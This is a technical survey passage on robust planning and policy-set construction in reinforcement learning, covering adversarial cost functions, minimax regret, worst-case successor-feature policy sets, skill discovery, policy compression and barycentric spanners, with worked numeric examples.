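McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, study a robot that must cross a building while an opponent tries to watch it with sensors the robot cannot detect. Each sensor placement gives every location a known cost. The planner must choose a policy without knowing the placement, so it looks for the policy whose expected cost under the worst placement is lowest. If it knew the placement, finding the least visible path would be an ordinary planning problem.

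The planner and the opponent play a zero-sum game. The planner picks a policy, the opponent picks a cost vector from a finite list, and the planner's expected cost is the dot product of the policy's occupancy measure and the cost vector. Because this product is linear in both, randomizing over deterministic policies has the same expected cost as following one randomized policy with the average occupancy measure, and randomizing over cost vectors has the same expected cost as using their average. We can therefore solve the game exactly by adding a variable for the worst cost and one constraint per cost vector to the linear program for occupancy measures.

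That program is large, and it makes no use of fast planning methods such as shortest-path search. McMahan and colleagues propose the double oracle algorithm, which does:

1. Each player starts with a list of one arbitrary choice, a policy for the planner and a placement for the opponent.
2. A small linear program solves the game restricted to the two lists and gives each player a lottery over its own list.
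3. The planner finds the best policy against the opponent's lottery, and the opponent finds the placement that is worst for the planner's lottery.
4. Each player adds its reply to its list, and the algorithm returns to step 2 until neither reply is new.

When neither reply is new, neither player can do better by changing its lottery, so the two lotteries also solve the full game. Before then, the replies give lower and upper bounds on the cost at the solution, and the planner can stop once the bounds are close enough.

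On a grid of 54 by 45 cells with 328 possible placements, the algorithm took 8.4 seconds and the full linear program took 104.2 seconds. The algorithm needed 47 rounds, so it considered at most 48 of the placements. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 placements, the algorithm took 18.3 seconds and the full program took 8,713 seconds, although the solver for the full program was running low on memory. McMahan and colleagues also describe a single oracle algorithm, in which only the planner's list grows and the opponent can use every placement from the start. It was slower on every test problem, especially when there were many placements.

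The worst case can matter even without an opponent. In another of their examples, robots compete at a welding task before three judges, who care about speed, power consumption and precision. Any judge can eliminate a robot, so only its lowest score counts.

### The worst loss instead of the worst value

Maximizing the worst-case value can produce overly cautious policies, because it gives most weight to rewards under which every policy does badly. Regret instead measures how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the same reward. Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, prove that finding the strategy with the smallest worst-case regret is NP-hard, whereas maximizing the worst-case value takes only a linear program.

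For a fixed policy, regret is a convex function of the reward, as in the proof of Cheng's theorem, so its maximum over a polytope of rewards lies at a corner. The difficulty is that there can be very many corners. If the reward for each of 50 state-action pairs can vary independently between two limits, the polytope has 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵.

A linear reward family on the simplex avoids this problem, since d features give only d corners. Among the six routes, the optimal values at the two corners are 10 and 9, so the largest regret of a policy with totals (x, y) is the greater of 10 − x and 9 − y. Route B has a largest regret of 4. Picking B with probability 5/7 and C with probability 2/7 gives totals of about (6.86, 5.86) and reduces the largest regret to 3.14. No single policy does better. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020)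 notes that hedging against several possibilities generally requires randomized policies.

For general reward polytopes, Regan and Boutilier describe an exact method in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. It keeps a growing list of rewards instead of policies. A linear program finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret over the listed rewards, and a second program searches the whole polytope for the reward that maximizes this policy's regret. If that regret is larger than the first program's answer, the reward joins the list. The second program is the slower one because it needs a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair. Letting these variables take fractional values made it far faster, and the error in the minimax regret stayed well under 10% on average.

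They also tested the criterion by asking a simulated user about the reward, with questions of the form "is the reward for this action at least b?". They compared policies chosen for minimax regret with policies chosen for the best worst-case value, which they computed with a version of the double oracle algorithm. In processes with ten states and five actions, the regret-based method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. Except in the early stages, its policies also had better worst-case values than the policies chosen to maximize worst-case value, because its questions removed more of the relevant uncertainty. In a server allocation problem with 900 state-action pairs, its questions covered 12% of the pairs, compared with 68% for the same questioning strategy based on worst-case values.

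### From one policy to a set

All these methods return a single policy, since the planner has to act before it knows the reward. Zahavy and colleagues apply worst-case training to an agent that learns w first and can then choose from a stored set. They look for the set of n policies that solves

max over sets · min over w in the ball · max over stored policies of w·ψ.

The innermost maximum is the set-max policy, and the other two steps look for the set with the best worst-case value.

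Zahavy and colleagues call a combination rule set-improving if it does at least as well as every stored policy on every task. They chose the set-max policy because it is the most conservative such rule. It only matches the best stored policy on each task, so its worst-case value is a lower bound for every other set-improving rule, including GPI. Choosing a stored policy at random is not set-improving, because it sometimes picks a policy worse than the best one for the task.

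Searching over all sets at once would be hard, so their algorithm adds one policy at a time:

1. Train a policy on a random weight vector and store it.
2. Find the weight vector w̄ in the ball at which the best stored policy has the lowest value.
3. Train a new policy on w̄.
4. If the new policy's value at w̄ is higher than that of every stored policy, store it and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

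Step 2 is a small convex optimization problem that takes little computation compared with training. The loop resembles the single oracle algorithm, except that the adversary chooses from a ball of rewards and the agent keeps the whole set of policies.

### Why every new policy helps

Let x be the point nearest the origin in the convex hull of the stored ψ vectors, and let |x| be its length. The worst-case value of the set is then −|x|, and if x is not the origin, the worst weight vector is −x/|x|.

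Every point y in the hull satisfies x·y ≥ x·x, since otherwise a small step from x towards y would come closer to the origin. At w = −x/|x|, every stored policy therefore has a value of at most −|x|. For any other w in the ball, the best stored policy has a value of at least w·x, because x is a weighted average of the stored vectors. Since w has length at most 1, w·x is at least −|x|.

If the policy trained on w̄ = −x/|x| has a higher value under w̄ than every stored policy, its ψ satisfies x·ψ < x·x, so a small step from x towards ψ reaches a point closer to the origin. The new hull contains this point, so the hull is closer to the origin and the worst-case value is strictly higher. This is the strict improvement theorem, which Zahavy and colleagues prove by showing that the worst weight vector is unique. The loop must end because there are finitely many deterministic policies.

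If the new policy is no better, no policy in the environment has a value above −|x| at w̄. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that adding any one policy would not help. With exact training, it also follows that no set of any size can have a higher worst-case value, because even the set of all policies has a value of only −|x| at w̄.

The guarantee of strict improvement depends on using the ball. On the simplex, several weight vectors can be equally bad, and training on one may not improve the value at the others. Suppose the stored set contains only route E = (5, 5), perhaps written by hand. E is worth 5 everywhere on the simplex, so the search for the worst weight vector may return any point. If it returns (1, 0), training finds A, but E is still the best stored route when w₁ is below 1/2, so the worst-case value stays at 5. If it next returns (0, 1), training finds D, but the value is still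 5 when w₁ is between 4/9 and 1/2. The worst-case value rises to 6 only with the third addition, B.

The choice of region also affects how varied the policies are. If the features are non-negative, the worst vector in a box of weights between −1 and 1 is always −1 for every feature, whichever policies are in the set. The loop would train one policy to avoid all features and stop. The ball limits the length of the weight vector, so the adversary concentrates the penalty on the features that the current policies collect most. This pushes the next policy towards other features, and Zahavy and colleagues credit this trade-off for the diversity of their sets.

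### The ceiling of −1/√d

The best achievable worst-case value depends on the environment, but it cannot exceed −1/√d when exactly one of the d features is active at each step. This limit is about −0.45 for five features and −0.32 for ten. In this case, the scaled ψ vector gives the share of discounted time that the agent spends on each feature, so its entries are non-negative and sum to 1. The shortest such vector has every entry equal to 1/d, and its length is 1/√d.

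The weight vector that sets this limit has −1/√d in every entry, so the agent receives the same penalty at every step whatever it does. All policies are therefore equally good for this reward, and each has zero regret.

### Dropping inactive policies

Zahavy and colleagues call a stored policy active if it attains the set's worst-case value at the worst weight vector found in the latest search. They prove that the agent can discard the inactive policies without lowering the worst-case value, and that the next training run still gives a strict improvement. Discarding these policies saves memory during the run.

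Carathéodory's theorem limits how many policies the agent has to keep. It states that any point in the convex hull of a set in d dimensions is a weighted average of at most d + 1 points of the set. The nearest point x is a weighted average of active policies, which all lie in the plane w̄·ψ = −|x|. This plane has d − 1 dimensions, so d policies are enough. If the hull contains the origin, there is no such plane and the limit is d + 1.

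This is far below the number of policies that full coverage can require. In the chain of d steps, where step k gives either +1 or −1 unit of feature k, covering the ball with the set-max policy took 2^d policies, or 1,024 for ten features. Maximizing the worst-case value takes only two, one that always takes +1 and one that always takes −1. For any w, the better of the two is worth at least 0, and no set can guarantee more because every policy is worth 0 when w = 0. However, with ten features and no discounting, both policies are worth 0 when half the weights are 1/√10 and the other half are −1/√10, while the optimal policy is worth √10, about 3.16.

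### The loop on the six routes

If the first training run uses w = (1, 0) and returns A, the loop on the simplex proceeds as follows. The fourth column gives the lowest optimal value among the weight vectors used so far, which is an upper bound on the worst-case value of any policy set.

| Run | w₁ | Route returned | Upper limit | Worst-case value of the set | Active routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
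| 1 | 1 | A | 10 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0 | D | 9 | 4.74 | A, D |
| 3 | 9/19 | B | 6.42 | 6.00 | B, D |
| 4 | 1/3 | C | 6.42 | 6.29 | B, C |
| 5 | 3/7 | B or C | 6.29 | 6.29 | B, C |

A, the only route found so far, has value 0 when only the second feature counts, so the second run trains on (0, 1) and finds D. The value of the better of A and D is lowest at their corner weight, w₁ = 9/19, where the two tie, and training there finds B. With B added, the lowest value is at w₁ = 1/3, where B and D tie at 6, and training there finds C. The lowest value is then at w₁ = 3/7, where B and C tie at 6.29. No route does better at that weight, so the loop stops.

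The first four runs match those of optimistic linear support, which needed seven in total. The methods then differ because optimistic linear support goes to the corner weight with the largest possible improvement, while the worst-case loop goes to the one where the stored set has the lowest value. At w₁ = 1/5 and w₁ = 5/7 the stored routes are worth more than 7, so the worst-case loop never checks for a better route there.

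That saves two runs here, but it can miss some routes. If the first run uses w₁ = 1/2 instead, it returns B. The next runs find D at w₁ = 0 and C at w₁ = 1/3, and the loop stops without finding A, which is the best route for every w₁ above 5/7.

On the ball, the loop misses more routes. If it starts with A, the lowest value is −10, at w = (−1, 0), where D and F tie at 0. If training returns D, the point nearest the origin on the line between A and D is 6.69 away. The corresponding weight vector is about (−0.67, −0.74), where training returns F. The hull now contains the origin, so the worst-case value is 0 and cannot rise, and the loop ends with A, D and F. If training returns F first, the loop ends with only A and F. If the loop starts with F, it ends at once. It never trains on a reward for which B or C is best, although these two routes collect the most in total.

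### Experiments on a grid and with simulated bodies

The main test used a 10 × 10 grid on which an agent started at a random position and could pick up objects of four classes. Each class had its own feature and a fifth marked empty squares, so exactly one feature was active at each step. Zahavy and colleagues trained each policy for 500,000 steps and used another 500,000 to estimate its ψ. The worst-case value rose with every added policy and reached the ceiling after three iterations. The policies also behaved differently from each other. For example, one visited only empty squares, while another mainly sought objects of two classes.

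GPI over the same policies did better than the set-max policy on the rewards where the set-max policy did worst. Zahavy and colleagues had no method for finding GPI's own worst reward, but they could bound GPI's worst-case value from below by the set-max policy's worst-case value and from above by what GPI earns on the set-max policy's worst reward.

With ten features, they compared the loop with two simpler ways to choose training rewards: rewarding a different single feature each time, and drawing weight vectors at random. The loop had a clearly better worst-case value than both, as expected, since it optimizes that value.

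The loop also did better than the baselines on average, which Zahavy and colleagues found a little surprising because they had not designed it for average performance. They evaluated the sets on 500 weight vectors drawn uniformly from the ball, with 10 random seeds. To reach an average value of 0.07, the loop needed two policies and the baselines needed four. To reach 0.1, the loop needed four and the baselines needed seven and nine.

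The likely explanation is that the loop trains the second policy on a reward that penalizes what the first one collects, so their ψ vectors tend to end up far apart. For every w in the ball, −w is equally likely, so any single policy has an average value of exactly zero, and the averages of 0.07 and 0.1 come entirely from choosing the best policy for each w. With two policies, the average value is half the average of |w·(ψ₁ − ψ₂)|, which is proportional to the distance between their ψ vectors.

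In an appendix, they required the weights to sum to zero, which rules out rewards that are the same at every step, and the resulting policies concentrated more on particular objects. When one feature is active at each step, this constraint should make no difference with exact training, because subtracting a constant from the reward and rescaling the rest doesn't change which policy is optimal. The change in the policies probably comes from imperfect learning. Close to the ceiling, nearly all of the unconstrained reward is a constant penalty, which makes it harder to learn from the small differences that should guide the agent.

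The second set of experiments used six simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of physics-based control tasks: an acrobot, a cheetah, a fish, a hopper, a pendulum and a walker. The features were the positions and velocities the agent observed, 3 to 24 numbers depending on the body, and each policy trained for two million steps. Without ever receiving the suite's own task rewards, the cheetah, hopper and walker learned several ways of moving and holding poses, and the pendulum learned to balance upright.

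The worst-case value improved as the loop added policies to the set. The ceiling of −1/√d does not apply to these features, so the improvement does not show how far the sets were from the best possible. Diverse behaviour is also weaker evidence than coverage, because a set of policies that look very different can still lack a good policy for many rewards.

### One randomized policy is enough for the worst case

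For the worst-case value, the agent gains nothing from being able to choose a policy after it learns w. Let P be the set of all achievable ψ, which is a polytope and therefore convex, and let W be the set of allowed weights, either the simplex or the ball. The minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved for zero-sum games, gives

max over ψ in P of (min over w in W of w·ψ) = min over w in W of (max over ψ in P of w·ψ).

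The right side is the lowest optimal value over all rewards, because the agent chooses after it sees w. No policy set can have a higher worst-case value. On the left side, the agent chooses a single ψ before it sees w. Every ψ in P belongs to some policy, possibly a randomized one, so one policy achieves the same worst-case value as the best set.

On the ball, this follows from the nearest-point argument. If x is the point of P nearest the origin, the policy with ψ = x has value at least −|x| for every w in the ball, and no set of policies can guarantee more.

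For the six routes on the simplex, this is the earlier lottery that picks B with probability 4/7 and C with probability 3/7. Its value is 6.29 for every weight vector, the same as the worst-case value of all six routes together.

Zahavy and colleagues also connect this single policy to apprenticeship learning, where an agent imitates an expert by matching the expert's feature totals. Without an expert, the same algorithms search for the mixture of policies whose ψ has the smallest length, and each round trains a new policy using the negative of the current mixture's ψ as the reward weights. They see no direct connection between these policies and those their own loop finds, because the two methods train on different rewards. The rewards do differ when each round mixes in the new policy by a fixed amount. If the algorithm instead computes the best mixture of all its policies in every round,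 the mixture's ψ is the nearest point x, and both methods train on the same rewards.

### What a set adds

Average values show how much a set improves on a single randomized policy. The table compares these averages on the simplex, with w₁ uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

| Policies | Worst-case value | Average value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy: B with probability 4/7, C with 3/7 | 6.29 | 6.29 | 3.71 |
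| One policy: B with probability 5/7, C with 2/7 | 5.86 | 6.36 | 3.14 |
| Set: B, C | 6.29 | 7.14 | 2 |
| Set: A, C | 5.71 | 7.29 | 1 |
| Set: A, B, C, D | 6.29 | 7.53 | 0 |

Storing B and C separately instead of mixing them raises the average by 0.86 but leaves the worst-case value unchanged. The pair A and C has an even higher average but a lower worst-case value.

The order of the choices does matter for regret. The minimax theorem applies to the value because w·ψ is linear in w, so an adversary who randomizes over weight vectors gains nothing over one who picks their average. Regret also contains the optimal value, which is convex in w, so randomizing can help the adversary. Suppose the adversary picks (1, 0) with probability 3/7 and (0, 1) with probability 4/7. Any single policy chosen in advance has an average regret of at least 3.14, although B and C have no regret at the averaged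 weights (3/7, 4/7). An agent that learns the weights first and has A and D in its set has no regret in either case.

The worst-case value also depends on where the features' zero points are. Suppose the agent receives 10 extra units of the first feature whichever route it takes. The best route for each w stays the same, and so do all the regrets. But the lowest optimal value is now 9, at w = (0, 1), and only D achieves it, since its new totals are (10, 9). The recommendation therefore changes from B and C to D, the route with the least of the first feature among A to D.

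One remedy is to measure value relative to a reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against the worst reward in a linear family to keep it from exploiting flaws in a proxy for the intended reward. It normalizes every reward to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, so adding a constant to a feature has no effect. It restricts rewards to weighted sums of known features, partly because too broad a set of possible rewards may make the policy overly cautious. Regret goes further by comparing the agent with the best policy for each reward instead of one fixed policy.

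If the agent may store only k policies, minimizing the largest regret means deciding which rewards should share a policy. The algorithm of Lutz and colleagues searches over ways to divide a list of environments into k groups and finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret for each group. It discards a partial division once a lower bound on its regret shows that it cannot beat the best division found so far. In a machine maintenance problem with k = 2, the algorithm found provably optimal pairs within about 100 seconds for processes with up to 501 states and, in a separate test, for lists of up to 100 environments. It considers only deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. With a policy that has memory, an agent could infer from its experience which environment it is in and act differently in each, so a single policy could do the job of several.

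A linear family contains infinitely many rewards, so one would first have to replace it with a finite list, such as the grid of weights used to bound the size of an ε-coverage set. With many features, this list soon becomes too long for an exact search.

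## One policy per vertex, per feature or per region (2021 to 2024)

The worst-case loop chooses its training rewards as it goes, so its final set depends on the starting reward and can lack good policies for many others. Another approach specifies in advance what the set should contain. Researchers have proposed sets with one policy per vertex of the occupancy polytope, per feature, or per region of similar behaviour. These sets differ greatly in size and in what they guarantee.

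### Skills at the vertices

The vertex discovery problem of Eysenbach and colleagues is to find the smallest set of policies that reaches every vertex of the state polytope. This polytope is the set of all achievable distributions of discounted time over states. In 2021 they knew of no practical algorithm that solves the problem exactly, but a year later Alegre and colleagues claimed that optimistic linear support does.

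They then asked how close an existing training method comes. Mutual-information skill learning needs no reward. It trains a policy with an extra input z, called a skill, and pushes the skills apart so that the states the agent visits reveal which skill it is following. The objective is

I(s; z) = Σ p(z) · KL(ρ_z ‖ ρ̄), summed over all skills,

where p(z) is the probability of choosing skill z, ρ_z is that skill's distribution over states and ρ̄ is the average of these distributions. KL(p ‖ q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of p(s)·log(p(s)/q(s)) over all states, which is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they separate.

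Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the optimal skills all lie at vertices, so each is optimal for some reward. But the skills usually leave out most of the vertices. At the optimum, all skills with positive probability are equally far from ρ̄, and no achievable distribution is further away. The entries of ρ̄ sum to 1, so |S| − 1 of them are free, and the common distance is one more unknown. Each skill adds one equation, so in general there can be at most |S| distinct skills.

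The count assumes that no larger group of vertices lies at the same distance from ρ̄. If one does, there can be more skills, but the extra ones don't increase the mutual information. By Carathéodory's theorem, |S| or fewer of the skills can produce the same average, and all are equally far from it.

With 20 states and four actions, there are at most 20 distinct skills, while the polytope can have up to about 10¹² vertices. Some earlier work used continuous or higher-dimensional z to try to learn more skills, but extra values of z only produce duplicates.

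Skills that maximize mutual information can miss a vertex that is the best policy for some reward. Suppose an agent makes one choice and then stays in one of three end states. Action P leads to these states with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), Q with (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and R with (0.35, 0.35, 0.3). If the agent uses P and Q equally often, the average distribution is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The KL divergence from this average is 0.45 bits for P and Q but only 0.22 bits for R, so giving R any probability would lower the mutual information. The optimal skills are therefore P and Q alone. But R is also a vertex, and if the reward is 1 in the third state and 0 in the others, R averages 0.3 per step while P and Q average 0.1.

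Eysenbach and colleagues show that two obvious fixes also fail. One is to measure the information between the skill and the state-action pair instead of the state. This raises the limit to |S|·|A| skills, but in an example with six vertices the method still found only three, as many as before. The other is to train one policy for each state-action pair, with a reward only for that pair. In an environment with three states and two actions, none of these policies was optimal for a reward given in either of two states. Training on one feature at a time fails in the same way in the six-route example, where it finds A and D but not B or C.

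### What the skills do guarantee

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the skills are optimal in a different sense. In their setting, the agent starts from one distribution over states and moves to another when the reward arrives, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the two. The average state distribution of the skills, ρ̄, is the starting distribution that minimizes regret plus this penalty under the worst possible reward.

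The agent can always move straight to the optimal distribution, so its total cost is at most the divergence of that distribution from the starting distribution, and for some rewards it cannot do better. The best starting distribution is therefore the centre of the smallest KL ball that contains the polytope, which maximizing mutual information finds. This gives a good starting point for learning, but not a set of policies to choose from. The result also assumes that the agent can adjust its distribution over states directly, which ordinary learning algorithms cannot do.

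Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, extend this picture to compare starting states. They define a state's potential empowerment as the highest mutual information that any skills can achieve from it, and prove that it equals the radius of the KL ball around everything the agent can reach from that state. All optimal skills lie on the surface of this ball. This is the same condition that limits the number of skills, so the result does not bring the skills closer to covering all vertices.

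They do add a guarantee about value. If each state's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance |S|, and the agent then picks the best skill for those rewards, its average reward per step is at least about half the mutual information in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). For the skills P and Q, the mutual information is 0.31 nats and the guarantee is 0.15, while the actual average is 0.68. Adding R would raise the average only to 0.72, although it triples the value when only the third state gives reward. A good average over random rewards is therefore weak evidence of coverage.

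More information does not always mean better adaptation either. Ji and colleagues compare two starting states. From the first, the agent can reliably reach either of two states. From the second, it can aim at any of three, but less reliably. The first has higher empowerment, but the second has a higher average reward after adaptation. With continuous states the mismatch can be extreme, because an agent can have any number of clearly distinguishable skills that all end within a tiny area, where they earn almost the same under any smoothly varying reward.

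### One policy per feature

If the agent uses GPI, the set does not have to contain an optimal policy for each reward. In *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates*, Safa Alver and Doina Precup aim for a set of only d policies that lets GPI obtain the highest total reward for every w.

Their theorem requires deterministic transitions and features that are either zero or a fixed positive constant. A feature might, for example, signal that the agent has just picked up an item of a certain type. No feature may be active on the first step. From every starting state, the agent must be able to collect every item of one type without picking up any other type. Alver and Precup call such features independent. They measure performance by total undiscounted reward.

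An independent policy collects one feature and none of the others. One can train the policy for feature i with any weight vector that has a positive entry for i and negative entries for the rest. The more common choice, a weight of 1 on feature i and 0 elsewhere, works less well because it does not penalize the agent for collecting other items in its way.

Under the independent policy for feature i, the agent collects only type i, so the policy's value for a new w is w_i times its total of feature i. With GPI, the agent compares these values, pursues the type with the highest value from its current position, and moves on to the next type when none of the first is left. It never pursues a type with a negative weight.

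The proof relies on a lemma that is not quite right. The lemma sets the totals of the other features to zero whatever the agent's first action is, but that action may itself land on an item of another type. GPI needs the nonzero totals in that case to detect when the agent's next step would pick up something harmful.

Alver and Precup give up on discounted optimality because they mistakenly believe that guaranteeing it would require a policy for each of infinitely many weight vectors. A convex coverage set is finite, and GPI over it is optimal for every w with discounting; the obstacle is that the set can be very large.

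### Results on item collection

Alver and Precup tested the idea on a 10 × 10 grid with red and green items and 50-step episodes. They trained two independent policies, one to collect red items and avoid green ones and the other to do the opposite. They then ran GPI on 17 weight vectors spread evenly over all directions except those where both weights are negative, which they considered uninteresting.

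GPI over the two independent policies did well on all 17 tasks. With policies trained on the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), or with a single policy that collects everything, GPI failed on tasks where one type was harmful. Adding up to three more policies to the independent pair made no difference. The pair also did better than the other two sets when the agent's moves failed with probability 0.125 or 0.25, although the theorem does not cover random transitions.

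The comparison with other methods shows how much a set can depend on chance. The worst-case loop of Zahavy and colleagues produced 13 different sets, depending on the first weight vector. Only four contained both independent policies, and one contained only a policy that avoids all items. Similarly, in the six-route example on the weight ball, the loop stopped at once if it started with route F. A mutual-information method, adapted to distinguish skills by the features they collect, found only policies that collect everything or nothing, even when Alver and Precup allowed more skills.

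The experiments also included two tasks outside the linear family. In one, the agent had to collect all items of one type before the other, and in the other it had to collect whichever type was more common. A second learner chose the weights for GPI to use in each state. With the independent policies, it learned faster than with the policies for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and it matched a network trained directly on each task.

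### Why discounting breaks the claim

With discounting, it matters when the agent collects an item, and GPI over independent policies can choose a bad order. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent starts at position (0, 0) of an open grid. A red item worth 1 lies at (10, 0), and a green item worth 0.5 lies at (2, 2).

The red policy reaches its item on step 10, so it is worth 0.9⁹ = 0.387. The green policy reaches its item on step 4 and is worth 0.5 · 0.9³ = 0.365. GPI therefore chooses the red policy. When the agent is at (2, 0), two steps from the green item, the red policy is still worth more, 0.478 against 0.45, so the agent continues toward the red item. It collects the red item on step 10 and the green one on step 20, for a discounted total of 0.455. Collecting the green item on step 4 and the red one on step 14 would give 0.619.

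Both orders give an undiscounted total of 1.5, so Alver and Precup's measure does not distinguish them. GPI loses about a quarter of the discounted value because neither stored policy collects both items, so neither policy's value reflects that the green item is almost on the way. A third policy trained on these weights would fix this case.

Discounting can also reduce the undiscounted total, because GPI uses discounted successor features. Suppose γ = 0.95 and a harmful item with weight −0.05 lies directly between the agent and an item worth 1. Walking through the harmful item gives a discounted return of −0.05 + 0.95 = 0.90, while walking around it takes two extra steps and gives 0.95³ = 0.857. Under GPI, the agent therefore walks through and ends with an undiscounted total of 0.95, although 1 was possible. For any γ below 1, there are harmful weights small enough to cause this.

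Setting γ = 1 does not solve the problem. Without discounting, waiting a step and then collecting an item is worth as much as collecting it now, so GPI does not favor moving over waiting.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can still collect the other features after collecting one. Among the six routes, A and D each collect only one feature, as independent policies should. But no route collects 10 of the first feature and 9 of the second, and the best route for equal weights is B. GPI finds B only because the agent can choose it with a single action.

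### One policy per region of behaviour

Mutti, Del Col and Restelli (2022), in *Reward-Free Policy Space Compression for Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that many policies behave almost identically in a given environment. They want a finite set of representatives such that every policy is close to one of them. To measure closeness, they scale the occupancy measures x to sum to 1 and compute

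D₂(π ‖ π′) = Σ x_π(s, a)² / x_π′(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

This is the exponential of the Rényi divergence of order 2. It equals 1 if the two occupancy measures are the same, and is infinite if π visits a state-action pair that π′ never visits. A σ-compression is a finite set that contains, for every policy π, a representative π′ with D₂(π ‖ π′) ≤ σ.

They chose D₂ because it measures how well data from one policy can be used to evaluate another. An agent can estimate the return of π from data collected under π′ by multiplying each sample by x_π/x_π′, and the variance of these multipliers is D₂ − 1. With a σ-compression, the agent can therefore evaluate any policy from the representatives' data, using a number of samples proportional to σ.

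Finding the smallest compression is a set cover problem. Each occupancy measure covers all those within σ of it, and we want the fewest that cover the whole polytope. We can write this as an integer program with a binary variable for selecting each achievable occupancy measure and a constraint that every achievable measure is within σ of a selected one. Set cover is NP-hard, and here there are infinitely many candidates.

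Mutti and colleagues instead treat the search as a game. One player places K policies, and the other looks for the policy that is furthest from all of them. Their algorithm begins with K = 1 and does the following:

1. Improve the second player's policy by gradient ascent until its distance from the nearest representative stops growing.
2. Move that nearest representative a small step towards it, and return to step 1 until the positions settle.
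3. Compute an upper bound on the distance from any policy to its nearest representative. If the bound is above σ, add another representative and start again.

Step 3 is necessary because gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum and miss a policy that is further away. Finding the furthest policy exactly is NP-hard, so the algorithm solves a linear program that can overestimate the distance but never underestimates it. The final set is therefore a valid compression, though it may be larger than necessary.

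They tested the method on River Swim, a chain of six states in which the agent can swim upstream, which often fails, or drift back down. With σ = 10, the algorithm returned three policies, although two would have been enough. For a reward at the upstream end, a learning algorithm restricted to these three policies found the best one in fewer than five iterations. With three policies from an evenly spaced grid, the learning algorithm ended with a much worse result, and with 20 grid policies it learned far more slowly.

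A tolerance of σ = 10 is very loose for River Swim, which has 12 state-action pairs. Molaei, Restelli and colleagues (2024) point out in *Statistical Analysis of Policy Space Compression Problem* that σ has no effect once it reaches the number of state-action pairs, because one policy that visits every pair equally often would then be close enough to all others.

### Closeness and reward

A policy close to its representative earns similar rewards. Mutti and colleagues use this to bound the loss from choosing the best policy in the compression instead of the best policy overall. They state that the loss is at most R/(1 − γ)·√(log σ) if rewards lie between −R and R.

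This bound is slightly too small. With one state and four actions, the uniform policy is a 4-compression by itself, because D₂ is four times the sum of the squared action probabilities, which is at most 4. If one action has reward 1 and the others have reward −1, the best policy gets 1 per step and the uniform policy averages −0.5. The loss is 1.5/(1 − γ), but the stated bound is 1.18/(1 − γ). Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on the difference between two distributions in terms of their KL divergence, gives √(2 log σ) instead of √(log σ), which raises the bound in this example to 1.67/(1 − γ).

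Even the corrected bound is weak unless σ is close to 1. At σ = 10, it exceeds the largest possible loss, 2R/(1 − γ). To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1·R/(1 − γ), σ must be about 1.005.

The example also shows how compression differs from coverage. A coverage set for the four actions needs all four deterministic policies, since each is the only optimum for some reward. The compressed set contains one policy, which is optimal only when all actions have the same reward. A coverage set needs the vertices of the polytope, whereas good representatives lie in its interior, where they visit every state and action often enough to provide data about all other policies. Mutti and colleagues therefore add a step that uses this data to search the original policy space for a better policy. The error of this step shrinks as the agent collects more data, but the search can be hard.

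Molaei and colleagues studied how much data it takes to estimate the representatives' occupancy measures, assuming that some procedure can compute the compression itself. When the agent does not know the transition probabilities, it can sample every state-action pair and estimate them. The total number of samples then grows like

γ²·|S|²·|A| / ((1 − γ)²·σ_TV²) · ln(2/δ),

where σ_TV is the allowed error in total variation (half the sum of absolute differences) and δ is the probability of failure. Their constants differ from one step to the next, so only the growth rate is reliable. With 20 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, σ_TV = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their starting inequality gives about 24 million samples. The number of representatives does not appear in the formula because accurate transition probabilities give accurate occupancy measures for every policy at once.

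They also derive a sample size for an agent that knows the transition probabilities. If the environment is small enough for a table, the agent could solve the flow equations for each policy exactly, without these samples.

### d policies that span all the others

A set of only d policies can provide a guarantee for every w without assuming anything about how the features relate to each other. Suppose we store policies with successor features ψ₁ to ψ_d, and every achievable ψ can be written as c₁ψ₁ + … + c_dψ_d with all coefficients between −C and C. If ψ* belongs to an optimal policy for w and v* = w·ψ* is its value, then

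|v*| = |c₁(w·ψ₁) + … + c_d(w·ψ_d)| ≤ C·(|w·ψ₁| + … + |w·ψ_d|) ≤ C·d·maxᵢ |w·ψᵢ|.

Dividing by C·d gives maxᵢ |w·ψᵢ| ≥ |v*|/(C·d).

Such a set, called a barycentric spanner, always exists with C = 1 if the achievable ψ span all d dimensions. One example is the set of d achievable vectors whose determinant has the largest absolute value. By Cramer's rule, the coefficient cᵢ of any other ψ is the determinant with ψ in place of ψᵢ, divided by the original determinant. Since the original has the largest absolute value, |cᵢ| ≤ 1.

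For the six routes, the determinant is largest for A and D, at 90, followed by A and C, at 80. A route with totals (x, y) equals (x/10)·A + (y/9)·D, so B is 0.8·A + 0.56·D, and all coefficients lie between 0 and 1. With a coefficient bound of C = 1 and d = 2 features, the guarantee is half the optimal value. On the simplex, A and D do worst at the corner weight w₁ = 9/19, where each reaches 74% of the value of B.

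The guarantee cannot be improved in general. Suppose there are d items, policy i collects only item i, and another policy collects all of them. The first d policies form a spanner, and when the weights are equal, each of them earns 1/d of the optimum. They are also independent policies, so with ten features the set-max policy may earn only a tenth of the optimum, while GPI over the same policies could collect every item.

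The absolute value in the guarantee is a more serious problem, because |w·ψᵢ| can be large when a policy does very badly. In the two-step chain, where step k gives either +1 or −1 unit of feature k, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) form a spanner. For w = (−1, 0), both have value −1, the worst possible, while the optimum is 1. The absolute value makes no difference if the features and weights are non-negative, since no policy's value can then be negative, or if all the coefficients are non-negative, as they are for A and D.
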